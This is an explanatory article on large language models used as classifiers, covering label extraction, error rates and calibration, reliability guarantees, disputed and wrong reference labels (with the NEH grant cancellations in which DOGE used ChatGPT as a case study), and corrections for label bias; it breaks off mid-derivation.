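# Large language models as classifiers: systematic errors, measurement and reliability guarantees

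## How does a language model assign labels, and what would a guarantee say?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Most people know these models as chat assistants, but organisations also use them as classifiers. An LLM classifier assigns each input one label from a list fixed in advance, such as "breaks the rules" and "does not break the rules" for messages on a social network.

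Software such as spam filters sorted text long before language models existed. The older methods learn from examples that people have labelled, and collecting enough of those takes time and money. A language model can start from a written description of the categories, which *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (Proboszcz and Cichosz, 2026) describes as its main appeal as a classifier.

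*LLM-as-classifier* (You, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) lists analyzing user feedback, triaging support requests and enforcing content policies among the uses of language models as classifiers. Newsroom America's report *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) quotes two companies with newer uses. Box, which manages business documents, classifies them and routes each to its next step, sending the less certain cases to human reviewers. Datadog, a monitoring company, scores how risky an AI agent's command is before the command runs. In all of these uses, the label triggers an action, often before anyone has looked at the case.

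### Getting a label out of a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text it computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. The most direct way to classify is to read off those probabilities without letting the model write anything. The developer supplies a prompt (instructions, perhaps a few solved examples, then the message) and stops at the point where the label would come. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, write the rule as

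$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \; p(y \mid x, C)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $C$ is the instructions and examples around it, and $Y$ is the set of permitted labels. The rule picks the permitted label with the highest probability. Suppose "yes" has probability 0.60 and "no" has 0.20, while tokens that are not labels share the remaining 0.20. The developer drops the other tokens and rescales the two label probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, so the chosen label, "yes", has a score of 0.75.

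Proboszcz and Cichosz add up the probabilities of different spellings of the same answer. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that labels of more than one token get probabilities that are too low, because the probability of "very positive", for example, is the product of two token probabilities. Lettering the options A, B and C avoids that problem, but a model may still favour certain labels regardless of the input, which researchers call label bias.

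Not every commercial service provides token probabilities. When Proboszcz and Cichosz wrote, GPT-4.1 was the last OpenAI series to offer them to outside developers. Without them, a program can search the model's written reply for the expected word, or the prompt can request a structured format such as JSON. Replies that the program cannot read are rare. Proboszcz and Cichosz ran four open models on 15 collections of medical abstracts, asking whether each abstract belonged in a literature review, and unreadable replies never exceeded 0.03% for any pairing of collection and prompt. They counted these replies, including one that ended in "Maybe", as "no", the more common answer in all 15 collections. This rule hardly matters at 0.03%, but it would cause many errors in the same direction if a model often refused to answer.

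A model that writes out its answer can reason first, which helps. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 models on a shared set of questions. The most accurate, Claude Opus 5.5, reasons before it answers. It got 81.1% right, at about 70 times the cost of a fast model. However, a written label alone doesn't include a score. Llama Guard, Meta's model for detecting unsafe content, has this limitation, so *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (Praharaj and Kasundra, 2025) derived a score from the token probabilities. A developer can also ask the model for a number. Proboszcz and Cichosz asked for one from 0 to 5 and found that first-token probabilities were better at ranking the relevant abstracts above the rest.

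Fine-tuning is the third route. Engineers continue the model's training on labelled examples of the task, sometimes after adding a classification head, a small set of extra layers that outputs one probability per class. You and colleagues object that this takes large labelled datasets and a lot of computing power, which makes it slow to adapt when the categories change. It can also damage the model's ability to write, so that it no longer explains its labels. To prevent this, *CLSGen* (2026) proposes a design with two outputs, one for the probability and one for the explanation. Where labelled examples are plentiful, methods that need much less computing power remain competitive. On the medical abstracts, models prompted with a few examples roughly matched both fine-tuned networks and naïve Bayes, a decades-old method that works from word counts. The language models in that comparison were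 small, though, and none was newer than GPT-4.1 mini.

Since September 2026, companies have also sold models solely for this kind of task. Deutscher (2026), in *Google enters decision model market with Gemini Decisions API*, reports that the startup TypeSafe AI launched the first "decision model", Jev, in mid-September; OpenAI followed in October and Google in November. A developer sends a question with its permitted answers and gets back a probability or confidence score, with no text to parse. OpenAI's service runs on GPT-6 Luna, a general model that developers can also query directly, so Chen and colleagues could test the same model both ways. It chose the right option 68.6% of the time through the decision service and 71.2% of the time when it wrote out its probabilities as text. An error rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model, prompt, method of reading the output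 and cut-off for acting on it, and may no longer apply if any of these changes.

### Counting the errors

Take a platform that receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 break a rule. Its classifier flags 90 of those 100, and it correctly leaves alone 95% of the other 9,900. A confusion matrix sets out the four possible outcomes:

| | Flagged | Left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 90 | 10 | 100 |
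| Does not break it | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the true share of cases that belong to the class, here 1%. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true members that the classifier finds, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-members that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. The false-positive rate is one minus specificity, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that belong to the class. Only 90 of the 585 flagged messages break the rule, so precision is about 15%.

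Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is about 95%. A classifier that never flags anything would have a higher accuracy, 99%, because it would label all 9,900 harmless messages correctly, but it would catch no violations.

The low precision comes from the prevalence. Five percent of a very large group outnumbers ninety percent of a small one. If $\pi$ stands for prevalence,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\pi)}$$

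Suppose the developer had tested the same classifier on a tidy set with 5,000 violations and 5,000 harmless messages. It would have found 4,500 violations and raised 250 false alarms, for a precision of about 95%. Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both settings, and a moderator who trusted the test figure would be in for an unpleasant first week. (The table also presupposes that somebody knows the right answer for every message. In practice the counts compare the classifier with reference labels, which people usually assign and sometimes get wrong.)

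If the classifier returns a score, the counts also depend on the cut-off. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a model scores every true failure at 0.40 and every sound case at 0.10. These scores separate the two groups perfectly, but at the usual cut-off of 0.50 the model flags none of the failures.

A classifier's confidence is calibrated when it matches its accuracy, so that labels given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A calibrated classifier may still be unable to tell cases apart. One that gave each of the 10,000 messages a 1% chance of breaking the rule would be perfectly calibrated and of no use to a moderator. Real models often can tell cases apart but are poorly calibrated. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Google's open model Gemma-4-31B chose correctly 73.9% of the time, but on 87% of questions it gave its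 choice a probability of at least 0.999. Even if all of its less certain answers were wrong, at least roughly one in seven of the near-certain ones must have been wrong too. Reasoning does not necessarily improve calibration. When Chen and colleagues allowed another open model, Qwen3.8-27B, to reason at length, its accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.6% while its average confidence rose from 81.4% to 97.4%, so the gap between the two nearly doubled.

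### The parts of a guarantee

All of these figures describe cases that somebody has already checked. A reliability guarantee concerns the cases that nobody has checked yet, and it needs several parts before it means anything. For the platform it might read like this:

> At most 2% of the posts that the system decides without a moderator get the wrong label. This holds with 95% confidence for public posts in English, provided that neither the mix of posts nor the system has changed since we drew the validation sample. The system decides at least 80% of posts without a moderator.

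The first thing to check is which error the guarantee limits. This one counts every wrong label equally, so if 1% of messages are violations, a system that leaves every message up would satisfy it. A platform concerned about missed violations needs a limit on the share of violations missed, and one concerned about wrongful deletions needs a limit on the share of deleted messages that were harmless.

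The guarantee also applies only to one population, here public posts in English, and to one pipeline. It doesn't cover private messages or posts in Portuguese. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) is unusually explicit about the pipeline limit. Its system checks mathematical answers by translating them into a language for computer-verified proofs. The guarantee covers the complete frozen pipeline, from generating the candidate answers to selecting one, but not answers that the system leaves unresolved.

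The level (2%) and the confidence (95%) are easy to confuse. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) keeps them apart in one line:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid s \ge \lambda^*] > \alpha\,\big) \le \delta$$

Here $R$ is the error on a case, $s$ is the system's score for its own answer, and $\lambda^*$ is the cut-off above which the system decides alone. The inner expression is the selective risk, the error rate among the cases that the classifier decides itself, and $\alpha$ is the highest level the user will accept. The outer probability concerns the validation sample, the cases with reference labels that the developer used to estimate errors and choose the cut-off. By chance, that sample may make the system look better than it is. With $\delta$ at 5%, this leads to a selective risk above $\alpha$ at most once in twenty such exercises. Chance can hide a high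 error rate in a small sample. Box's product manager reported equal accuracy for the new and the old service on 30 insurance certificates, but even a system that got 30 randomly drawn cases all right could, at 95% confidence, have a true error rate of more than 9%.

The mathematics also relies on assumptions, usually exchangeability, which means that shuffling the validation cases and future cases together would not change their joint probability distribution. A random sample of last month's posts meets this assumption if next month's posts resemble last month's. An election, a new kind of scam, or a user who has worked out what the classifier misses may well violate the assumption.

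Finally, the guarantee has to state coverage, the share of cases that the classifier decides itself. A classifier can abstain on a case, usually leaving it to a person, and one that always abstains never makes an error. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) credits earlier research with the point that a limit on error is insufficient without a guaranteed rate of action. Even with high coverage and low selective risk, a classifier can miss a sizable share of violations. Suppose the platform sends all 585 flagged messages to moderators and lets the classifier decide the other 9,415. Coverage is 94% and the selective risk is 10 in 9,415, about a tenth of one percent. All ten errors are violations that stay up, and they make up a tenth of all violations.

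A benchmark score provides very little of the information a guarantee would. Jev's 72.6% in the tests by Chen and colleagues is an equally weighted average over 87 tasks, and no company has a workload with that mix. The mix matters a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 91.6% on knowledge questions and 61.6% on forecasting. The scores are good evidence for choosing which models to try, but Chen and colleagues warn against taking a high score as proof that a model can be trusted with decisions that affect people's health, safety, money or legal position. The word "calibrated", which Google's Choi and Yu (2026) use in the full title of *Gemini Decisions API*, is also little assurance for a particular workload, because a model can be calibrated on one mix of inputs and overconfident on another. OpenAI tells developers to set their thresholds with labelled examples from their own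 application, in a guide to its service quoted by Levin (2026) in *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai*.

Even a complete guarantee normally applies to an average. Suppose the platform's limit is 5% and the classifier makes 500 errors in 10,000 messages, which just meets it. If 9,000 of the messages are in English and 270 of those are mislabeled, the English error rate is 3%. The other 1,000 messages, in a second language, then contain 230 errors, a rate of 23%, and the guarantee still holds. To protect speakers of the second language, the platform has to set a separate limit for their messages and check it on a large enough sample.

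A guarantee for a single case is even harder to give. Someone whose post was removed wants to know whether that decision was right, but a 5% limit on the average error rate does not limit the chance of error for their post to 5%, because it may be a kind of post that the classifier nearly always gets wrong. No sample contains many posts exactly like it, so any error rate estimated for that post depends on further assumptions about which other posts resemble it.

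## How can anyone know the correct label?

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds research and public programmes in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in 2025 to cut federal spending, chose which grants to cancel, partly by using ChatGPT. Associations of scholars and writers sued, and the lawsuit made public the prompt, the spreadsheets and sworn testimony from the people who used them. Outsiders rarely see an LLM classifier in this much detail. Even so, nobody could have calculated its error rate, because the correct labels had never been defined.

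### The humanities grants

Executive orders had told agencies to stop funding work connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology". Before DOGE arrived, NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one "high", "medium" or "low" for promoting any of these, or "N/A" if they saw no risk. The counts that follow come from the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), a filing by one side in the case.

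For each of the 1,162 grants that the staff rated "N/A", Justin Fox of DOGE pasted the short description from the agency's spreadsheet into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The reply had to begin with "Yes" or "No", followed by a brief explanation, all in fewer than 120 characters. Because the answer came first, the explanation could not have guided it, unless the model reasoned out of sight before replying. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), the federal judge's ruling in the case, says the government later admitted that Fox did not define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

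Fox then marked as DEI every grant that the staff had rated low, medium or high and every grant for which ChatGPT had answered yes, 1,057 in total. Any press figure based on counting all 1,057 as ChatGPT's own flags, including a flag rate of 91% (1,057 of 1,162), is therefore wrong. The ruling describes this combination correctly in one passage but loosely in another. The plaintiffs did not state how many times ChatGPT answered yes, but they mentioned about 400 other grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. If all of those were among the 1,162, ChatGPT flagged roughly 760, or about two-thirds.

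Some of the answers are hard to defend under any definition of DEI. ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted to build a pavilion for a full-size whale skeleton and promised visitors an "inclusive" experience. It also answered yes for the digitising of old Boston Pops concert broadcasts, because they were "valuable cultural heritage". A third project traced how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building codes. ChatGPT explained only that the industry had influenced officials and affected waste management, then added the tag "#DEI".

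The labels had a limited effect on which grants survived, because DOGE also cancelled most of the grants that nobody had flagged, which it presumed were wasteful. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. But a yes label ruled a grant out. Fox's colleague Nate Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep.

NEH staff had already labeled all 1,162 descriptions, and every yes from ChatGPT contradicted their label. The staff may have been right, in which case the precision of ChatGPT's flags was zero, or they may have missed a great many cases. The staff and ChatGPT may also have answered different questions, since a project can relate to diversity without promoting it. Two people could have found out which explanation was correct by reading the full applications for a random hundred of the disputed grants. DOGE didn't look into the disagreements.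 When Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, asked DOGE to spare the "N/A" grants as harmless, Fox and Cavanaugh refused.

Fox also did not check how ChatGPT interpreted "DEI", which a trial on a few dozen grants with agreed labels would have shown, and he took no steps to prevent unequal treatment by race or sex. The prompt did not allow ChatGPT to answer that a description was too short to judge. Fox and Cavanaugh did not open the applications. Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into the "DEI Rationale" column of the merged spreadsheet, and nobody at the NEH knew that a machine had written them. The cancellation letters still carried McDonald's name. They used standard wording about agency priorities and did not give the label, so a grantee whose project ChatGPT had misread could not contest it.

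On May 7, 2026 McMahon rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination, calling it "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers as its own. The government could not name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. McMahon held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She added that it made no difference whether the labels were coherent, because the government had singled out grants for ideas it disfavoured. Even perfectly accurate labels would therefore not have made the cancellations lawful.

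The government appealed on July 6, 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, and the case was still open in late August. The Constitutional Accountability Center's undated page *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* describes the appeals court as considering the case, so the appeal appears to be undecided.

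### Undefined, disputed or simply wrong

Several quite different things can be behind a label that looks wrong, and each needs its own remedy.

The category itself may be undefined. The people involved in the grants case had at least three definitions of DEI. Fox counted any grant about a particular minority group, whether defined by ethnicity, culture, race, gender or religion. McDonald testified that he associated DEI with advancing a social or political point of view. McMahon quoted dictionaries, which describe DEI as a set of values and policies about fair treatment and inclusion. A grant to digitise African American newspapers from mid-twentieth-century California was DEI by Fox's rule, but McDonald said it was not. Both men had understood the grant's description but were applying different definitions of DEI, so adding more annotators would not have settled which of them was right.

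The remedy is to write a definition of the category before anyone starts labeling, including how to handle borderline cases. For example, a project might count only if its purpose is to change how an institution recruits or treats people, and the study of a minority's history would not count. People may well object to that rule, but they can still apply it to the newspapers and get the same answer.

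Even with a good definition, careful people will disagree about some cases. A platform that prohibits insults has to decide about "nice work, genius", which may be contempt from a stranger or affection from a friend. Raw agreement between annotators can hide how common such cases are. Suppose two moderators each flag 10 of the same 100 messages and give the same label to 90 of the 100. That sounds reassuring, but they agree on only 5 of the 15 messages that either of them flagged. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for this, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

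$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.90, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each moderator had flagged 10% of messages at random, which is $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$. Kappa is then about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Finally, an annotator can simply make a mistake, such as clicking the wrong button or skipping the second half of a long post. Showing annotators the case again, along with the definition, is a practical way to tell these situations apart. Someone who made a slip will correct it. People who honestly disagree will stand by their labels and can explain why. If they start asking what the category is supposed to mean, the definition needs more work.

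### What to do when people disagree

Most projects settle disagreement between annotators by majority vote, and the resulting label doesn't show that the case was disputed. If 60% of all qualified annotators would call a message an insult, about 35% of random three-person panels would still produce the opposite reference label. A classifier marked wrong on this message may therefore have given the label that most qualified annotators would choose.

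*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) studies a related problem, in which a single annotator would accept more than one label. Annotators usually have to pick one anyway, and people and models may pick differently. Suppose the annotators consider both "remove" and "leave up" defensible for 100 borderline messages but, when forced to choose, leave 80 up. A classifier that leaves up all 100 scores 80% and one that removes all 100 scores 20%, even though the annotators would consider every decision by either classifier defensible.

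Guerdan and colleagues proposed that annotators mark every label they consider reasonable. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, they used forced-choice labels to select the best model for judging the output of other AI systems. The selected model performed up to 31% worse than the one they found with the fuller labels. That is the worst case of many comparisons, but it is large enough to make the extra question to annotators seem worthwhile. The method helps less when a platform must decide whether to remove a post, because it has to choose one outcome even if both are defensible. The fuller labels can still identify the cases in which a written rule or a person has to make that choice.

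A company that wants to replace its annotators with a model faces a narrower question: does the model fit in with them as well as they fit in with each other? Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this into a statistical procedure. It needs at least three people who label the same modest set of items, which the model labels too. The tester sets one annotator aside and checks, item by item, whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the remaining people. A tie counts in favour of both. The tester then repeats this for each annotator in turn. The model beats annotator $j$ if the data support

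$$\rho^{\text{model}}_j > \rho^{\text{human}}_j - \varepsilon$$

where $\rho^{\text{model}}_j$ is the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the annotator, $\rho^{\text{human}}_j$ is the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model, and $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model's lower cost. A model that beats at least half of the annotators passes.

Suppose the model and an annotator called Ann label 100 items. They tie on 80, the model does better on 8 and Ann does better on 12. The model therefore does at least as well as Ann on 88% of items, and Ann does at least as well as the model on 92%, a gap of 4 points with a standard error of about 4.5. With an allowance of 15 points, the model counts as beating Ann. With an allowance of 10 it does not, because the sample is too small to rule out a true gap of more than 10 points. The result therefore depends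 on the chosen allowance. Calderon and colleagues suggest a larger allowance when the annotators are expensive experts, which makes sense for a research budget but is harder to accept when people hired experts because mistakes are serious.

In their experiments with six models on ten datasets, the models could replace the annotators on some tasks but not others. Those models are now old, so the individual results matter less than the procedure. Its main limitation is that it treats a group of people as the standard for judging a model. On the grants, ChatGPT might well have passed if all three annotators had applied Fox's idea of DEI, and might have failed if they had all applied McDonald's idea.

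### What wrong reference labels do to a score

The labels in published test sets contain mistakes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. They used an algorithm to find suspicious labels and paid people to check them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, as were at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a well-known image collection. Correcting the labels could change which of two models scored higher.

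The effect on a measured accuracy is easy to work out for two labels. Let the classifier's true accuracy be $a$, and let a share $e$ of the reference labels be wrong, independently of the classifier's own mistakes. The two agree when both are right or when both are wrong, so the apparent accuracy is

$$A = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

A classifier that is right 98% of the time, checked against labels of which 5% are wrong, appears to be right $0.98 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0.05 = 93.2\%$ of the time. Of the 68 apparent errors in 1,000 cases, only 19 are real. In the other 49, the classifier was right and the reference label was wrong. A twentieth real error goes unnoticed because the reference label is wrong too. An engineer who studied the apparent errors to fix the classifier would spend nearly three-quarters of the time on cases it got right.

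If $e$ is known, the formula can be turned round to recover the true accuracy:

$$a = \frac{A - e}{1 - 2e}$$

This only helps if the estimate of $e$ is accurate. With the same apparent accuracy of 93.2%, a reference error rate of 4% would imply a true accuracy of 97.0%, and a rate of 6% would imply 99.1%. To estimate $e$, someone has to relabel a random part of the sample much more carefully. When the rate is near 5%, estimating it to within a percentage point requires well over a thousand cases.

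Wrong reference labels distort measured sensitivity far more when the class is rare. Suppose a perfect classifier sorts the 10,000 messages from the earlier example, of which 100 break a rule, and 5% of the reference labels are wrong in each group. The annotators correctly mark 95 of the violations, but they also mark 495 harmless messages as violations. The classifier flags only the 100 real violations, so it appears to find 95 out of 590, a sensitivity of 16%. Real annotators probably make fewer mistakes on obviously harmless messages, but even a small error rate on those messages can make the measured sensitivity much too low.

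As models improve, wrong reference labels account for a growing share of their apparent errors. If 5% of the labels are wrong, nobody can tell from a score of 95% whether the classifier is perfect. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) created "platinum benchmarks" by going through fifteen existing benchmarks and removing or correcting questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers. The leading models of the time still failed some simple questions in the cleaned sets, including school-level math word problems, and these failures could more credibly be attributed to the models.

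Vendrow and colleagues looked for bad questions by inspecting those where a model's answer differed from the reference answer. This saves a lot of work, but it misses questions where every model gives the same wrong answer as the reference.

### When the classifier and the annotators make the same mistake

The calculation so far assumed that the classifier and the annotators make their mistakes independently. Often they don't. Let $c$ be the classifier's true error rate and $s$ the share of cases in which both the classifier and the reference label are wrong. With two labels, both being wrong means that they agree, so

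$$A = 1 - c - e + 2s$$

The classifier's measured accuracy exceeds its true accuracy when $s$ is more than half of $e$, meaning it repeats more than half of the annotators' mistakes. For example, if 5% of the reference labels are wrong, a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% would appear to be 86% accurate if its mistakes were independent of the annotators'. If it repeated four out of five of the annotators' mistakes, it would appear to be 93% accurate.

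Checking only the disagreements makes this worse. In that last example, the classifier and the reference labels disagree on 7% of cases. If an expert reviews all of these and corrects the reference labels that were wrong, the classifier's score rises from 93% to 94%, while its true accuracy is still 90%. The gap comes from cases where the classifier and the reference labels agreed on the wrong answer, which the expert never reviewed. An audit therefore has to include a random sample of the agreements.

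An annotator who reads the same misleading summary as the model is likely to make the same mistake. One who sees the model's answer first may accept it, particularly if it comes with a plausible explanation. If DOGE had asked Fox to grade ChatGPT's answers, he would probably have found few errors. He testified that ChatGPT had correctly labelled a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust, because it concerned marginalised female voices. The best reference labels come from people who have not seen the model's output and who know more about the case than the model did. For the grants, the annotator would have needed the full application.

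### Training a classifier on labels that a model wrote

A model copies another model's mistakes most closely when it is trained on that model's labels. Many companies and researchers deliberately train classifiers this way because a large model is expensive to run on millions of documents. They have the large model label a few thousand, then train a much smaller classifier on those labels. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, tested how much this reduces accuracy. They trained the same small classifier on each dataset's original labels and on labels from two versions of the open model Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). They repeated every training run five times. The table shows average accuracy in percent, measured against the original labels.

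| Task | Original labels | Labels from the 3B model | Labels from the 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 93.84 | 93.33 | 92.95 |
| Products, by category | 96.26 | 66.05 | 92.74 |
| Political manifestos, by stance | 83.56 | 66.02 | 71.51 |
| Tweets, hateful or offensive | 91.13 | 86.86 | 83.89 |

The fall from 96.26% to 66.05% in product sorting came from using the smaller labelling model, and the 7B model closed most of the gap. Both are tiny by the standards of late 2026, and a current model would presumably do better on products. The results for manifestos and tweets are more worrying because using the 7B model still lowered scores by 12 and 7 points respectively, and on tweets it did worse than the smaller model. Lu and Smith found that the labelling models and the classifiers trained on their labels both did badly on the less common classes, which are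 often the ones a classifier is meant to find.

More data of the same kind does not repair this. Lu and Smith split the trained classifier's expected error into two parts:

$$\text{error} \approx \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_S) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_S \,\|\, \hat{P})\big]$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. $P$ is the true relation between texts and labels, $P_S$ is the labelling model's version of it, and $\hat{P}$ is what the small classifier learns. The second term shrinks as the number of examples grows, but the first depends only on how wrong the labelling model is, so more labels from the same model don't reduce it. In the experiments, accuracy stopped improving earlier with model-written labels than with the original ones.

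The trained classifiers were also less stable. With the original labels, 82% of the predictions about manifestos stayed the same across all five training runs, compared with only 30% with labels from the 7B model. A document's label then depends heavily on which run someone deploys, and the average accuracy doesn't show this.

Lu and Smith tried two repairs. The first was to replace the labels about which the 7B model was least certain with the original ones. This produced no detectable gain in accuracy on any of the four tasks, which suggests that the model made many of the harmful mistakes with high confidence. The second was to query the model several times with different examples in the prompt and replace the labels that changed. This worked much better, raising accuracy to 95.14% on products and 81.58% on manifestos. Lu and Smith write in their introduction that neither repair stabilised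 the training, but by their own figures the second restored stability on manifestos almost completely. However, it requires several queries per document and someone to supply correct labels for the unstable cases.

Lu and Smith could measure these losses only because they kept the original labels for testing. A company without such labels might test the small classifier against more labels from the large model. Suppose the task has two labels, the large model is right 90% of the time, and the small one agrees with it on 97% of new cases. The measured accuracy would be 97%, but the true accuracy could be anywhere from 87% to 93%.

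## What systematic errors does the model add?

A language model makes mistakes even when the category is clear and the reference labels are right. Some are random and partly cancel out over thousands of cases. Others are systematic. They skew the results in the same direction each time, so labelling more cases does not reduce them. A model may favour one label whatever the input, or make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. Developers have fairly good corrections for favoured labels, but these do not equalise errors between groups and can widen the difference.

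### What shifts a label's probability before the model reads the input

A language model used as a classifier can favour one label word over another, but the words' relative frequency in the training text is a poor predictor of which one it favours. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* illustrates the common frequency explanation with the review labels "good" and "atrocious", where the model is biased towards "good" because it appears far more often in the training text. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on 20 pairs of label words. They looked for label collapse, in which a model gives at least 80% of a balanced set of inputs the same label and is right little more often than chance. In 14 collapsed cases, one label word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other,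 and the model collapsed to the more common word in only seven. The label the model favoured before it saw any solved examples was a better predictor, matching the direction of collapse in 33 of 45 cases. Developers therefore have to measure this initial bias, because they can't infer it from word counts.

Label length matters too, because multiplying token probabilities penalises long labels. Taking the geometric mean instead, which is the $n$th root of the product for a label of $n$ tokens, can favour long labels, because later tokens are often easy to predict from the first. Suppose a model gives "Business" a probability of 0.05, then "&" 0.90 and "Finance" 0.95. The product is about 0.043, but its cube root is 0.35, which beats the one-token label "Health" at 0.20, even though "Health" was four times as likely as "Business" at the first token. When Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta,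 sorted questions from Yahoo by topic, raw probabilities produced too many short labels such as "Health" and "Sports", and geometric means produced too many "Business & Finance" labels.

Lettering the options A, B, C and D removes differences in length, but the letters and their order then affect the model's choice. Reif and Schwartz cite experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which models favoured options in certain positions. In their own tests, label bias was usually lower on the 18 tasks with interchangeable labels, such as letters or numbers, than on tasks with meaningful labels, but it was still considerable. A developer can check for an order effect by running the same cases again with the options reversed and seeing whether any labels change.

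Solved examples in the prompt usually help, but the results depend heavily on which ones the developer picks. Reif and Schwartz gave Llama-2 7B five sets of eight examples for each task and scored it by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity into one figure between 0 and 1. The average F1 was 0.57 with the best set for each task and 0.36 with the worst. The sets that gave the worst results also tended to produce the strongest label bias. An uneven mix of labels among the examples did little harm until seven or all eight had the same label.

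The order of the examples can reverse the label a model favours. Guo and Yuan replaced the labels "positive" and "negative" in a sentiment task with "ancient" and "modern". When the labels of the eight examples alternated, three of the five models answered "ancient" at least 93% of the time. When the same examples were grouped by label, all five models answered "modern" for most inputs.

The wording of the prompt can also determine whether the model gives a label at all. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, to infer race from the names of 200 American voters. The model labelled 50% of the names with the basic prompt, 82% when told that the results were for academic research, and 1% when asked for "ethnic or cultural background". With the academic wording, accuracy among the labelled names fell from 80% to 61%.

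### Two measures of label bias

Accuracy is a poor way to detect any of this. On a balanced test with two labels, a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%, and so does a model that guesses. Reif and Schwartz use two measures that look for the bias directly. One compares the model's average probabilities with an even split:

$$\text{BiasScore} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y \in Y}\left|\,\bar{p}(y) - \frac{1}{|Y|}\,\right|$$

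Here $|Y|$ is the number of labels and $\bar{p}(y)$ is the average probability that the model gives label $y$. To keep a common class from dominating, the developer first averages within each true class and then across classes. The other measure, the relative standard deviation of class accuracy (RSD), compares how often the model is right on each class:

$$\text{RSD} = \frac{1}{acc}\sqrt{\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Y|}(acc_i - acc)^2}$$

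where $acc_i$ is the accuracy on class $i$ and $acc$ is the accuracy on all cases.

BiasScore and RSD can disagree sharply. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 and "no" 0.45 for every input in a balanced test. The BiasScore is only 0.05, but the model gets every "yes" case right and every "no" case wrong, so the RSD is 1. Conversely, a model that classifies harmless messages and violations correctly, but gives the correct label a much higher probability for harmless messages, has an RSD of zero and a BiasScore well above zero. This model doesn't favour one label regardless of the input, so a high BiasScore alone is weak evidence of a problem.

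Reif and Schwartz applied both measures to ten open models on 279 tasks. With two examples or none in the prompt, the Llama-2 models had an average RSD of at least 0.6. Eight examples lowered it to about 0.4, and adding more barely helped. On a balanced two-label task with 70% accuracy, an RSD of 0.4 means the model is right on 98% of one class and 42% of the other. Models tuned to follow instructions had a lower RSD than the untuned versions but often a higher BiasScore.

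### Dividing by the answer to an empty input

The standard correction, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021, starts from a simple model of the bias. Suppose that the probability of a label is proportional to two factors:

$$p(y \mid x, C) \propto b(y)\, e(x, y)$$

The factor $b(y)$ is the pull of the label itself, given the prompt $C$, and $e(x,y)$ is the support that the input $x$ gives it. An empty input, written $\varnothing$, should support all labels equally, so the probabilities that the model returns for it are proportional to $b(y)$ alone. Dividing by them leaves only the support from the input. The developer then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

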